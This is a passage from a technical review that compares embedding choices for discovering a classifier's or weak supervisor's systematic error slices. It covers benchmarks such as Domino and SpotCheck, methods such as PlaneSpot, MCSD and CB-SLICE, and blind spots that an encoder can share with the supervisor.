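| Photographs | CLIP | 0.570 | BiT | about 0.48 |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT | 0.765 | BiT | 0.695 |
| EEG recordings | EEG-CLIP | 0.697 | Seizure classifier | 0.532 |

On photographs, embeddings from an untrained network with random weights still scored about 0.34. So part of every score must come from the labels and predictions, or from simple visual patterns that even an untrained network preserves.

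The medical results are weaker evidence that text itself helps. ConVIRT was trained on X-rays from the same collection, paired with radiologists' reports, whereas BiT was a general image encoder. The comparison included no image-only encoder pretrained broadly on X-rays, so ConVIRT's advantage could come from the reports or from familiarity with X-rays. The EEG result comes from only 30 synthetic settings, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly. At least some of the EEG slices consisted of young patients, and the reports often mentioned age.

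### What the tie between CLIP and BiT suggests

BiT, which was trained without captions, matched CLIP on the trained photograph classifiers, so the advantage over the classifiers' own embeddings seems to come more from broad pretraining than from language. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*, a summary by Domino's developers, reports that embeddings trained with text beat those from a single kind of data by at least 9 points. For photographs, that is true of the synthetic models but not of the trained classifiers.

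The synthetic settings may favour encoders trained on captions because the simulated errors follow the annotated category exactly. If the slice is "people with glasses", everyone with glasses is equally likely to get a simulated error. Encoders trained on captions may be especially good at separating categories like this, which people name. A real classifier may fail only on thin frames or dark photographs, and an encoder that groups images by appearance could find those errors just as well.

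Language does help describe the slices. To name a slice, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class from the slice's own average embedding, then finds the phrase whose text embedding best matches the result. On photographs, the top phrase out of thousands was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of noisy-label slices. BiT has no text embeddings, so someone using it would need another way to describe the slices.

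The audited image classifiers had no broad pretraining. Each was a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained from random weights for at most ten passes through the altered dataset. Because training was short and stopped early if validation performance stopped improving, the extreme collapse described in the previous section is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The networks may never have learned many of the features that CLIP and BiT represent.

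Weak supervisors often have broad pretraining, like the language models that Burns and colleagues used. If CLIP and BiT did better because of their broad pretraining, a pretrained supervisor's own embeddings may be much less of a handicap, provided that fine-tuning hasn't removed the useful features. Domino's benchmark can't test this because it contains no pretrained image classifiers.

A broadly pretrained encoder isn't always better, either. In the GEORGE experiments, it beat the classifier's own features on only one of four datasets, faces. Two of the others, digits and skin lesions, look little like everyday photographs. In the third, birds, the slices come from a correlation with the background, and a model's own embeddings work best on slices of that kind.

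The clustering algorithm can matter more than the embedding. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared algorithms on the same CLIP embeddings, and Domino scored 0.639 on rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, about twice as much as GEORGE, the next best method. That difference is larger than the 15-point gain from replacing the classifiers' own embeddings. Domino still identified only 36% of the slices in the full benchmark, and rare slices were generally the hardest to find.

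### A later method and its encoder comparison

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, also kept the embeddings fixed and improved the algorithm. Their method, MCSD, looks for inputs that have high losses and are also close neighbours in the embedding space. It first links each input to its ten nearest neighbours, setting q<sub>ij</sub> to 1 if input j is one of input i's neighbours and to 0 otherwise. It then gives each input a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, chosen to maximize

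Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>l<sub>i</sub> + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>j</sub>q<sub>ij</sub>

where l<sub>i</sub> is the audited model's loss on input i, and λ sets the importance of closeness. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice, and the inputs with the highest weights form it.

Suppose λ is 1 and every member of the slice has a weight of 1. Adding an isolated mistake with a loss of 3 raises the total by 3. Adding an input with a loss of only 0.5 raises it by 12.5 if six of its neighbours are in the slice and it is also a neighbour of six members. The method therefore selects a dense group containing many errors over scattered errors with the highest losses.

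Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on the 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark. With CLIP embeddings, MCSD improved on Domino's precision-at-10, from 36.2% to 47.4% for correlation slices, from 52.5% to 61.1% for rare slices and from 51.7% to 60.6% for noisy-label slices. They found that the classifier did better on some of the annotated "error" slices than it did overall, so they scored only the worst slice in each setting. If the original comparison included such slices, its scores partly measure the ability to find groups that weren't causing errors.

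They then tried different encoders with MCSD, but only on CelebA. The audited classifier identified blond hair, with 76.4% accuracy on blond people and 98.2% on everyone else. The table shows its accuracy on the slices MCSD found with each encoder, so a lower figure means a slice with more errors.

| Encoder | Accuracy on blond slice | Accuracy on non-blond slice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 design | 33.8% | 75.7% |
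| CLIP, ResNet-50 design | 29.3% | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels | 32.8% | 67.0% |

All three encoders led to slices with many errors, and the one trained without text did at least as well by this measure as the CLIP encoder used in the main experiments. This fits the tie between CLIP and BiT, but the evidence comes from a single dataset and classifier, and the comparison leaves out the classifier's own embeddings. Yu and colleagues also measured how tightly each slice's members cluster, and both CLIP encoders scored higher than the third. However, any such measure depends on the embedding space used to calculate it, so it isn't a neutral way to compare encoders.

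Their text experiment suggests an option between own embeddings and an independent encoder. They audited a BERT model they had trained to detect toxic comments, using embeddings from a pretrained BERT of the same size. MCSD found a group of toxic comments on which the detector was only 25.2% accurate, compared with 61.2% on toxic comments overall. Someone with a fine-tuned supervisor could similarly embed the data with the version from before fine-tuning, which has the broad pretraining but hasn't yet learned to ignore differences within a class. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the pretrained BERT's embeddings with the fine-tuned model's.

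### Equal scores can hide different slices

Two encoders can reveal similar accuracy gaps between groups and still find different groups. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) ran a simplified Domino on a chest X-ray classifier that detects enlarged hearts. The accuracy gaps were similar whether they used ordinary CLIP or BiomedCLIP, which was trained on medical images and text. In a follow-up study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), they examined what the members of each group had in common. Four of the 15 BiomedCLIP groups were associated with lung disease, but none of the CLIP groups were. BiomedCLIP also produced a group of older patients, while CLIP produced a group of men with a high body-mass index. The researchers suggest combining encoders to find a wider range of groups.

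The accuracy figures are similar partly because some groups hardly depend on the encoder. With either encoder, the worst group had an accuracy of 61% and consisted mainly of X-rays that the classifier had labelled positive. Domino uses the predictions as well as the embeddings, so it can form such a group with almost any encoder. If the classifier were the weak supervisor, this group would mostly show that its "positive" labels are often wrong, which a per-class error rate would also show.

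The simplified method is closer to the weak-supervision setting than the original because it leaves the true labels out of the clustering formula. One could run it on all of a supervisor's labels, including the unchecked ones, and use the gold set only to estimate each cluster's error rate. Bissoto and colleagues had over 22,000 labelled test images for that step, so their results don't show how well it would work with a few hundred.

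### Newer encoders and supervisors that are already CLIP

There is less evidence about newer encoders such as DINO, which learns from images alone, and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from images and text. No study seems to have directly compared either with a classifier's own embeddings on known error slices. Indirect evidence suggests that DINO would group inputs differently from CLIP. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) examined pairs of images that one encoder rated as very similar and the other did not. CLIP tended to match images with the same kind of object or the same written text, even in different styles, whereas DINO emphasized visual similarity. DINO might therefore be better for finding errors caused by lighting or texture, and CLIP for errors tied to a type of object, but this is a guess.

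CLIP is also not independent when it is the supervisor. *Beyond Benchmarks* embedded photographs of military vehicles with PE-Core-L, a recent CLIP-type encoder. The same model was the classifier under audit, and its accuracy on three videos from Ukraine was 81%, 45% and 88%. The embeddings were therefore the classifier's own and had the limits described in the previous section.

A different encoder can help detect labels that a model assigns confidently but wrongly. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) checks labels from CLIP or SigLIP with an image-only encoder, DINO or MoCo, by measuring how closely an image resembles typical examples of each class. The method checks one prediction at a time, so it could help filter weak labels but wouldn't show what the wrong ones have in common.

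### When a model's own representation does better

The most favourable recent results for own representations come from classifiers designed to make them readable. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) audits concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size and background, and then choose a label from those predictions alone. The method clusters a model's mistakes by the model's scores for the concepts that most influence its labels. On models that learned both steps together, its precision-at-10 was 0.83 for birds, compared with 0.62 for Domino, which uses CLIP embeddings. The scores were 0.84 and 0.64 for faces, 0.91 and 0.86 for cats and dogs, and 1.0 and 0.41 for pairs of handwritten digits.

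CB-SLICE and Domino differ in their algorithms as well as their embedding spaces. CB-SLICE clusters only the mistakes, while Domino has to separate them from correct predictions. The bottleneck models had also learned from labels for the attributes that defined the slices, including the birds' backgrounds and the people's hair colour. On ordinary classifiers without concept labels, Domino with CLIP outscored GEORGE with the classifier's own embeddings by 6 to 19 points on all four datasets, but these methods also use different algorithms.

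A representation taken from inside the supervisor can therefore work very well if training has forced it to keep the relevant features. Using concept labels to do this requires guessing which concepts will matter before knowing where the supervisor fails.

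## Why do some benchmarks favour the model's own embeddings?

Eyuboglu and colleagues found that Domino recovered more error slices with CLIP embeddings than with the audited classifier's own. Plumb and colleagues ran Domino on a different benchmark, SpotCheck, and found the reverse. The benchmarks differ in their images and in how the researchers caused the classifiers' errors, and both differences probably affect which embeddings work better.

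### How SpotCheck plants errors

SpotCheck's images are simple computer drawings. Each has a white or grey background and may contain a square, a rectangle, a circle or some text, in varying sizes, colours and textures. A network learns to detect whether an image contains a square. To plant an error slice, SpotCheck mislabels every training image that has a chosen combination of features, such as a square and a circle. The slices in the main experiments were narrow, each defined by five to seven features.

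The networks learned the wrong labels, with accuracy close to zero inside the planted slices and about 99% outside them. This left little room for other weaknesses, so Plumb and colleagues could also measure the false discovery rate, the share of proposed groups that match no true slice. They tested four methods on 100 configurations of one to three slices each. Every method received correctly labelled test images that contained a square, and could propose up to ten groups.

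| Method | Source of embeddings | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Audited model | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | Audited model | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Barlow | Separate model trained to resist small image changes | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The two methods that use the audited model's own embeddings scored highest, but the four methods also differ in how they group images. Spotlight searches the embedding space for the centre around which the average loss is highest, counting nearby images more than distant ones. The region must cover a minimum share of the data, since otherwise it could shrink to a single bad mistake. Barlow fits a decision tree, which splits the images by testing one coordinate of the embedding at a time. Plumb and colleagues think such trees are poorly suited to the task, so Barlow's low score may have little to do with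 its embeddings.

### PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map

PlaneSpot is Plumb and colleagues' own method. It works on one true class at a time:

1. Take the audited model's last-layer embeddings of the images in the class.
2. Reduce them to two coordinates with scvis, a neural network that tries to keep similar images close together, and rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add a third coordinate, the model's confidence in the true class multiplied by a small weight w.
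4. Fit a mixture of Gaussian clusters, using a statistical criterion to choose how many.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

The ranking favours large clusters with many errors. A cluster of 40 images with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, ahead of a cluster of five images that are all wrong, which scores 5.

Plumb and colleagues reduced the embeddings to so few dimensions because clustering is generally easier that way. On 50 separate configurations, the discovery rate was 0.85 with two dimensions, 0.86 with four, 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with sixteen. The reduction method also mattered. PCA, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most, reached 0.70 with two dimensions, while t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods, reached 0.86.

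The confidence coordinate matters even more. In tuning runs on 20 configurations, raising its weight w from 0 to 0.025 raised the discovery rate from 0.57 to 0.95. This is a problem for using PlaneSpot on unchecked weak labels, because the coordinate records confidence in the true class, which is unknown for those inputs. The supervisor's confidence in its own label is available, but it will be high wherever the supervisor is confidently wrong.

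### What happened when only Domino's embeddings changed

To separate the embedding's effect from the algorithm's, Plumb and colleagues ran Domino on the audited model's last-layer embeddings instead of CLIP's. Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. The standard errors of the two discovery rates are 0.04 and 0.03, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Domino then did as well as Spotlight (0.79). PlaneSpot still led Domino by eight points, and that lead must come from its algorithm, since the two methods now started from the same embeddings.

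Plumb and colleagues swapped the embeddings in only one direction, and only on the drawings, so they didn't run Spotlight or PlaneSpot on CLIP embeddings. Yu and colleagues did, on the public part of Domino's benchmark, and PlaneSpot came last. Its precision-at-10 was 26.1% for correlation slices, 18.1% for rare slices and 29.4% for noisy-label slices, compared with 32.3%, 28.7% and 43.2% for Spotlight. Domino did better than both on all three slice types. The benchmark changed along with the embeddings, so CLIP may not be the reason PlaneSpot did worse. But PlaneSpot's success on SpotCheck clearly doesn't mean its algorithm is better in every embedding space.

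Plumb and colleagues also checked whether some features made a slice harder to find. All four methods were worse at finding slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. In general, the performance of PlaneSpot and Spotlight varied less with the features that defined a slice, such as stripes or the presence of a circle, than the performance of Domino and Barlow did. A likely reason is that a network must use the features that define the planted errors to reproduce them, whatever those features are. CLIP learned which features to emphasize from captioned images, and that training doesn't guarantee that stripes on a small square will affect an embedding much.

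Some of the remaining failures came from the clustering algorithm rather than the networks' own embeddings. When PlaneSpot missed a slice, on average 57% of the slice's images were in groups that combined several true slices. In eight of the ten configurations where this was most common, the true slices were visibly separate in maps of the embeddings, but the clustering algorithm had joined them. Every method also did worse as the number of slices rose from one to three. A real supervisor may well have more than three kinds of error, so these discovery rates are probably optimistic.

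### On photographs the advantage is less clear

Plumb and colleagues repeated the comparison on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The networks learned to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted slices were groups such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", in which every training label was again wrong. The networks didn't always learn the planted errors, so the researchers kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which recall was at least 20 percentage points lower on every planted slice than elsewhere.

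Even with looser thresholds for counting a slice as found, the discovery rates were still much lower: 0.48 for PlaneSpot, 0.38 for Domino, 0.14 for Spotlight and 0.09 for Barlow. PlaneSpot and Spotlight both use the model's own embeddings, yet their rates differ by 34 points, about twice the difference that swapping embeddings made on the drawings. PlaneSpot's lead over Domino is only 10 points, and each score has a standard error of 0.05, so the lead could be due to chance. Domino did better than PlaneSpot on networks with a single broad slice, such as "zebras".

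Plumb and colleagues suggest that CLIP suits COCO better than SpotCheck because COCO's photographs look more like CLIP's training data. A smaller experiment on OpenImages, another photograph collection, gave similar results. Its networks learned to tell birds from other animals, with particular kinds of bird mislabelled, and the discovery rates were 0.61 for PlaneSpot, 0.57 for Domino, 0.56 for Spotlight and 0.39 for Barlow.

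When the researchers mislabelled whole slices of photographs, methods using the model's own embeddings sometimes matched or beat Domino with CLIP. In Domino's benchmark, which also used photographs, the model's own embeddings were nearly 15 points behind. The type of image therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole conflict, although the comparison is rough because the algorithms differ.

Besides discovery rate, it matters whether people can correctly describe the model's failures from the groups a method finds. In the user study by Johnson and colleagues, people did this more often with groups from Domino, which used CLIP's embeddings, than with groups from PlaneSpot, which used the audited model's own.

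### What a network must represent to be wrong

Another possible explanation is the way the researchers planted the errors. A network that learns to be wrong about a whole region of inputs has to recognize that region, whereas one that is wrong about a rare or lightly mislabelled group may never have learned to recognize the group. Neither research team tested this inference directly, but a short calculation shows why it is plausible.

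Consider only the training images that contain a square. Suppose a share s of them belong to the slice, and a fraction α of the slice's labels wrongly say "no square". If the network can't tell the slice from the rest, the best it can do is give every image a probability sα of "no square". If it can recognize the slice, it can give a probability of α inside and 0 outside. Recognizing the slice lowers the average training loss by

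H(sα) − s H(α), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For a slice that makes up 5% of the images, the results are:

| Share of the slice's labels that are wrong | Reduction in average loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.199 |
| 30% | 0.047 |
| 10% | 0.015 |

When 30% of a slice's labels are wrong, recognizing the slice lowers the loss by only about a quarter as much as when all of them are wrong. Even a network that recognizes the slice should still predict "square", because 70% of its labels are "square".

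Plumb and colleagues also tried planting errors in other ways, and the results fit this pattern. Mislabelling every image in the slice always worked. When they gave each image in the slice a 50% chance of a wrong label, the networks learned all the intended errors in 36 of 50 configurations, and with a 30% chance they did so in only 5. Leaving the slice out of training never worked, presumably because a network that has learned what a square looks like can recognize one in a new combination.

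In Domino's benchmark, the noisy-label slices had wrong labels for 1% to 30% of their images, a range in which a network benefits little from recognizing the slice. The rare slices had correct labels, but a network gains nothing by separating a rare subclass from the rest of its class if they all have the same label. It may then misclassify the subclass because it never learned the relevant features. By contrast, the classifier has to encode the misleading cue in correlation slices, and on these its own embeddings came closest to CLIP.

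The size of the accuracy gap matters too. Within one true class, own embeddings must differ between a slice and the remaining inputs if the classifier's accuracy differs, as the discussion of GEORGE explained. The difference has an exact lower bound. Let P and Q be the distributions of embeddings inside and outside the slice. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one region of the space. One such region consists of all embeddings to which the output layer gives the correct label, so

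total variation distance ≥ |accuracy outside the slice − accuracy inside it|

In SpotCheck this bound is close to 1, its maximum, so a single boundary separates nearly all of the slice from nearly everything else. With only one slice, a method could largely succeed by collecting every misclassified image. Domino's benchmark accepted any classifier whose accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower on the slice. For a slice within one true class, a gap of that size guarantees a distance of only about 0.1, so the two distributions could overlap almost completely.

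How the networks were trained could also have contributed. Plumb and colleagues planted their errors by fine-tuning pretrained networks, whereas Domino's photograph classifiers started from random weights and may have had poorer features. To separate these explanations, someone could plant both rare and fully mislabelled slices in the same photographs, train the same network on each, and run one algorithm with both kinds of embedding.

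### Which supervisors resemble each case

A supervisor resembles SpotCheck's networks if it learned from labels that were consistently wrong about some kind of input. Suppose the people who labelled its training data marked every post in a certain dialect as abusive. Apart from the dialect, the harmless posts among these look much like other harmless posts, so the supervisor can repeat the mistake only by recognizing the dialect, and its own embeddings should reflect the dialect. The same applies to a supervisor deliberately trained to mislabel a particular kind of input.

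The supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments were trained on correct labels, so their errors more likely come from unfamiliar inputs or from distinctions they never learned to make. These errors resemble Domino's rare slices, which makes Domino's results in favour of an independent encoder the better guide. But Burns and colleagues' supervisors were pretrained language models, so they may represent far more than Domino's small classifiers did.

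Even for a supervisor that learned consistently wrong labels, SpotCheck makes the task look easier than it is, because every image given to the methods contained a square. If a network has learned to answer "no square" for images with both a square and a circle, every image it wrongly labels "no square" contains a circle, but so do some of the images it correctly labels "no square". As with the necktie classifier, the embedding must represent both features to isolate the wrong labels, but the training labels don't require the network to represent squares in images with circles.

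### Clustering errors by the model's own concepts

CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by auditing concept bottleneck models, which have to represent a set of named concepts because they choose labels from those alone. The method first collects the model's mistakes on a validation set and scores how strongly each concept affects the label. If c<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability that concept i is present, and ŷ is the model's predicted distribution over labels, the score is

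T<sub>i</sub> = (1 − c<sub>i</sub>) D(ŷ<sub>i=0</sub> ‖ ŷ) + c<sub>i</sub> D(ŷ<sub>i=1</sub> ‖ ŷ)

where ŷ<sub>i=0</sub> and ŷ<sub>i=1</sub> are the label distributions after someone sets the concept to "absent" or "present", and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the mistakes in each true class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It then clusters the mistakes by the model's scores for those concepts, favouring groups whose members share both the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. Finally, it describes each group by the concepts that most affect whether a mistake belongs to it.

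One group consisted of land birds that the model had labelled as water birds. The photographs had water in the background, but the model correctly labelled about 80% of land birds on water, so the background couldn't be the whole cause. CB-SLICE's description of the group included a wrong prediction of "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds. An encoder that doesn't use the model's predictions might have grouped these photographs by background and missed the role of size.

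In other groups, the model predicted all the descriptive concepts correctly but still chose the wrong label, usually because the combination was rare in its training data. CB-SLICE can therefore help distinguish encoder errors from output-layer errors, which the labels alone can't do.

The comparison with Domino in the previous section used models that learned to predict concepts and labels at the same time. The table below gives results for models that learned to predict concepts first, then labels. Each cell gives precision-at-10, followed by the share of the whole proposed group that belongs to the true slice.

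| Dataset | Domino (CLIP) | GEORGE (own embeddings) | CB-SLICE (own concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| Faces | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

CB-SLICE had the highest precision-at-10 on every dataset except cats and dogs, where it tied with GEORGE. But training a model on concepts doesn't seem to be enough to make its own embeddings useful. GEORGE's precision was lower on models trained on concepts than on ordinary classifiers for birds (0.22 against 0.34), faces (0.49 against 0.55) and digits (0.17 against 0.33), and higher only for cats and dogs (0.83 against 0.64).

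CB-SLICE also has an easier task, because it clusters only the model's mistakes. The two known slices make up about 5% of the bird validation set but about 44% of the mistakes, a figure calculated from the accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report for each group. They think clustering only mistakes probably explains much of CB-SLICE's advantage. They didn't run its algorithm on the mistakes' CLIP embeddings, which would have shown how much the concept space itself contributes.

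The CB-SLICE paper checked whether its results depended on the encoder inside the audited model by replacing the bird model's ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121. CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 hardly changed, at 0.79 for models trained in two stages and 0.82 for models trained jointly. Domino's precision on the two-stage models fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although it used CLIP embeddings both times. The new network made different errors, and this alone changed Domino's score by more than the 15 points that separated CLIP embeddings from the model's own in Domino's original benchmark.

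CB-SLICE is hard to use on a weak supervisor mainly because few supervisors are concept bottleneck models. Konforti and colleagues note that one can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network, but this still requires concepts that describe the data well. The bird models learned from 112 labelled bird attributes and four kinds of background. For cats and dogs, the researchers used CLIP to assign the concept labels, which saved annotation work but meant that the model's "own" concepts came partly from an independent encoder. If the list of concepts omits the one that explains an error, as a list for product reviews might omit sarcasm, CB-SLICE can describe the error only with the concepts on the list.

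## Which supervisor errors does an independent encoder miss?

Unlike CB-SLICE, an independent encoder doesn't need a list of concepts, but its training has already determined which differences between inputs count most. Those differences may be unrelated to why a supervisor fails.

Suppose a weak supervisor answers 400 yes-or-no questions, 100 each on law, medicine, sport and geography. Ten questions on each topic contain a double negation, such as "Is it untrue that Peru has no coast?" The supervisor gets these 40 wrong and the rest right. An encoder that groups questions by topic would produce four clusters with an error rate of 10% each, so none would look worth investigating. An encoder that groups them by grammatical form would put all 40 mistakes in one cluster.

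### Differences that barely affect distance

Text encoders tend to sort by topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the headline closer to the negation, and the ninth gave both the same similarity score. In a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in the pair about 23% of the time.

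Cao also used a harder test, in which an encoder must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates and a negation can cancel an antonym. Eight general-purpose encoders averaged 58.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so their embeddings contain some information about double negation.

Information can be present in an embedding and still have almost no effect on clustering. In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, Moghadasi (2026) measured this for positive and negative film reviews, using eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026. With the best encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a linear probe identified the sentiment of 91.3% of sentences. But the average cosine similarity between sentences was only 0.029 higher when they had the same sentiment than when they had opposite sentiments. Across all eleven encoders, this margin ranged from 0.003 to 0.064 and was no larger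 for newer or bigger ones.

The reason is that sentiment accounts for little of the variation among embeddings. In Qwen3-Embedding-4B, only 4.3% of the variance lies along the line joining the two class averages. K-means chooses clusters that reduce the squared distances within them. Splitting by sentiment would reduce those distances by at most 4.3%, and splitting by topic will usually reduce them more. Moghadasi attributes this to training on pairs that match in topic, such as titles and articles, since rave and scathing reviews of the same film match almost perfectly in topic.

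An independent encoder may also miss errors that depend on numbers or negation. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that 19 of 24 text encoders placed numbers more by how they are written than by their value. If a supervisor misjudges weights above 100 kg, such an encoder may not usefully separate "101 kg" from "99 kg". *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that, in one audio-language model, negating a sound in a description moved the embedding only 12% as far as replacing the sound with another.

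It is possible to amplify a faint feature. Cao multiplied each coordinate k of an embedding by a weight

w<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>a v<sub>k</sub></sup> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>a v<sub>j</sub></sup>

where v<sub>k</sub> measures how much more that coordinate contributes to a sentence's similarity with its paraphrase than with its negation, and a sets the strength of the adjustment. Weights learned from 200 examples raised accuracy on the harder test from 59.2% to 73.7%. Moghadasi instead trained a small network on 4,000 labelled sentences to bring embeddings with the same sentiment together. This worked well for sentiment, but the new embeddings lost 38 to 41 points on a general test of sentence similarity.

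Both methods require knowing which feature to amplify. Someone who already suspects double negations could simply search the questions for them.

### Photographs that CLIP places together

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for differences that CLIP misses by comparing it with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so it is below 0.1 in CLIP and above 0.8 in DINOv2 for these pairs.

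The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of the pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. The researchers then sorted the differences into nine kinds and tested whether various CLIP-type encoders could match both images in a pair to the right descriptions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Encoder | Parameters | All pairs | Colour and appearance | Orientation |
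|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14 | 0.4 billion | 19.3% | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| SigLIP, ViT-SO-14 | 0.9 billion | 37.8% | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| DFN, ViT-H-14 | 1.0 billion | 39.3% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| EVA02, ViT-bigE-14+ | 5.0 billion | 33.3% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

Tong and colleagues concluded that larger models and more training data helped with only two kinds of difference: colour and appearance, and the state or condition of an object. Each kind of difference, including orientation, has only 15 pairs, so the gaps in the orientation column amount to one or two pairs. The overall scores are more reliable, but they partly reflect how the researchers chose the images. As *un²CLIP* (2025) notes, they selected pairs that the original CLIP placed close together, which puts that model at a disadvantage against later encoders. They also searched only for differences that CLIP misses and DINOv2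 captures, so the results can't show how many DINOv2 misses and CLIP captures.

Some of the missing detail is still inside the encoder. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which feeds the output of the same frozen CLIP image encoder into a language model. On pairs of images in which one object was to the left or right of another, CLIP matched both images correctly 1.9% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 93.2%. CLIP summarizes an image in one vector, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors for different patches of it. LLaVA-1.5 scored 8.7% on the same test when retrained on the summary vector alone.

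Slice discovery normally uses one vector per image, so it loses this detail too. Li and colleagues also turned LLaVA-1.5 into an encoder that produces one vector for an image and a question together. It scored 95.1% with the question and 0% without it. An auditor could use such an encoder to group photographs by an object's position, but only after guessing that position matters.

Newer image encoders are generally better. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a language model averaged 55.0 across eleven benchmarks with the best SigLIP 2 encoder and 49.8 with OpenAI's CLIP. These averages don't show whether a newer encoder still has a particular blind spot. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), training CLIP to imitate DINOv2's similarities raised one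 CLIP model's score on CLIP-blind pairs only slightly, from 12.6% to 15.6%.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An encoder may also be a poor fit for a whole domain, as CLIP seemed to be for SpotCheck's simple drawings. Inputs unfamiliar to an encoder can be hard to detect, because it returns an embedding for anything in the right format.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) used recent encoders to score 73 small-business web pages on the originality of their design. The scores from SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 had a correlation of only 0.44. SigLIP 2, which was trained to match images with text, gave the pages similar embeddings because their subject matter was similar, whereas DINOv3 was more sensitive to visual style. If a supervisor misjudged pages with cluttered layouts, DINOv3 would probably be better for finding those errors. But long screenshots are unlike the natural images on which researchers have evaluated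 the DINO encoders, and the study had not yet compared its scores with human judgements.

A specialised encoder can help, but training one requires suitable data, such as the clinical reports that Eyuboglu and colleagues paired with brain recordings. The encoder may also emphasise the wrong features for a given supervisor. For example, an encoder trained on medical reports will emphasise features that doctors write down, but a supervisor might fail because of a scanner setting that no report mentions.

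An independent encoder can be a poor fit even for ordinary photographs if the label concerns only a small part of the image. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an embedding of a whole photograph can't distinguish several detections in it. It separately embeds each detected object and a region twice as large around it, then joins the two vectors. In one case, a car detector had marked three barrels as a car, and the larger region showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. A supervisor that labels single sentences in long documents may need similar treatment.

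### Blind spots shared with the supervisor

An encoder is most useful if it represents the distinctions that the supervisor misses. Suppose 100 distinctions matter for a set of labels, and the supervisor and the encoder each miss 20 of them. If their misses were independent, they would share about four, and the encoder could help reveal the other 16 that the supervisor misses. If they shared 15, the encoder could help with only five, even though it would be just as good overall.

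The clearest evidence that models can share weaknesses comes from models that share a component. Tong and colleagues compared CLIP's scores on the nine kinds of visual difference with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's image encoder, and found correlations above 0.7. If either were the weak supervisor, CLIP would be a poor choice of independent encoder.

Models without a common component can also share weaknesses, and orientation may be one. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, showed six recent vision-language models four views of a room, one of which had been altered. When the alteration was a rotated object, the best model picked the correct view 9.5% of the time, compared with 76% for people and 25% for guessing. CLIP-type encoders are also weak on orientation, so their embeddings may be least useful for finding a supervisor's orientation errors.

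Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that language models often choose the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They found that more capable models had more mistakes in common, even after adjusting for chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

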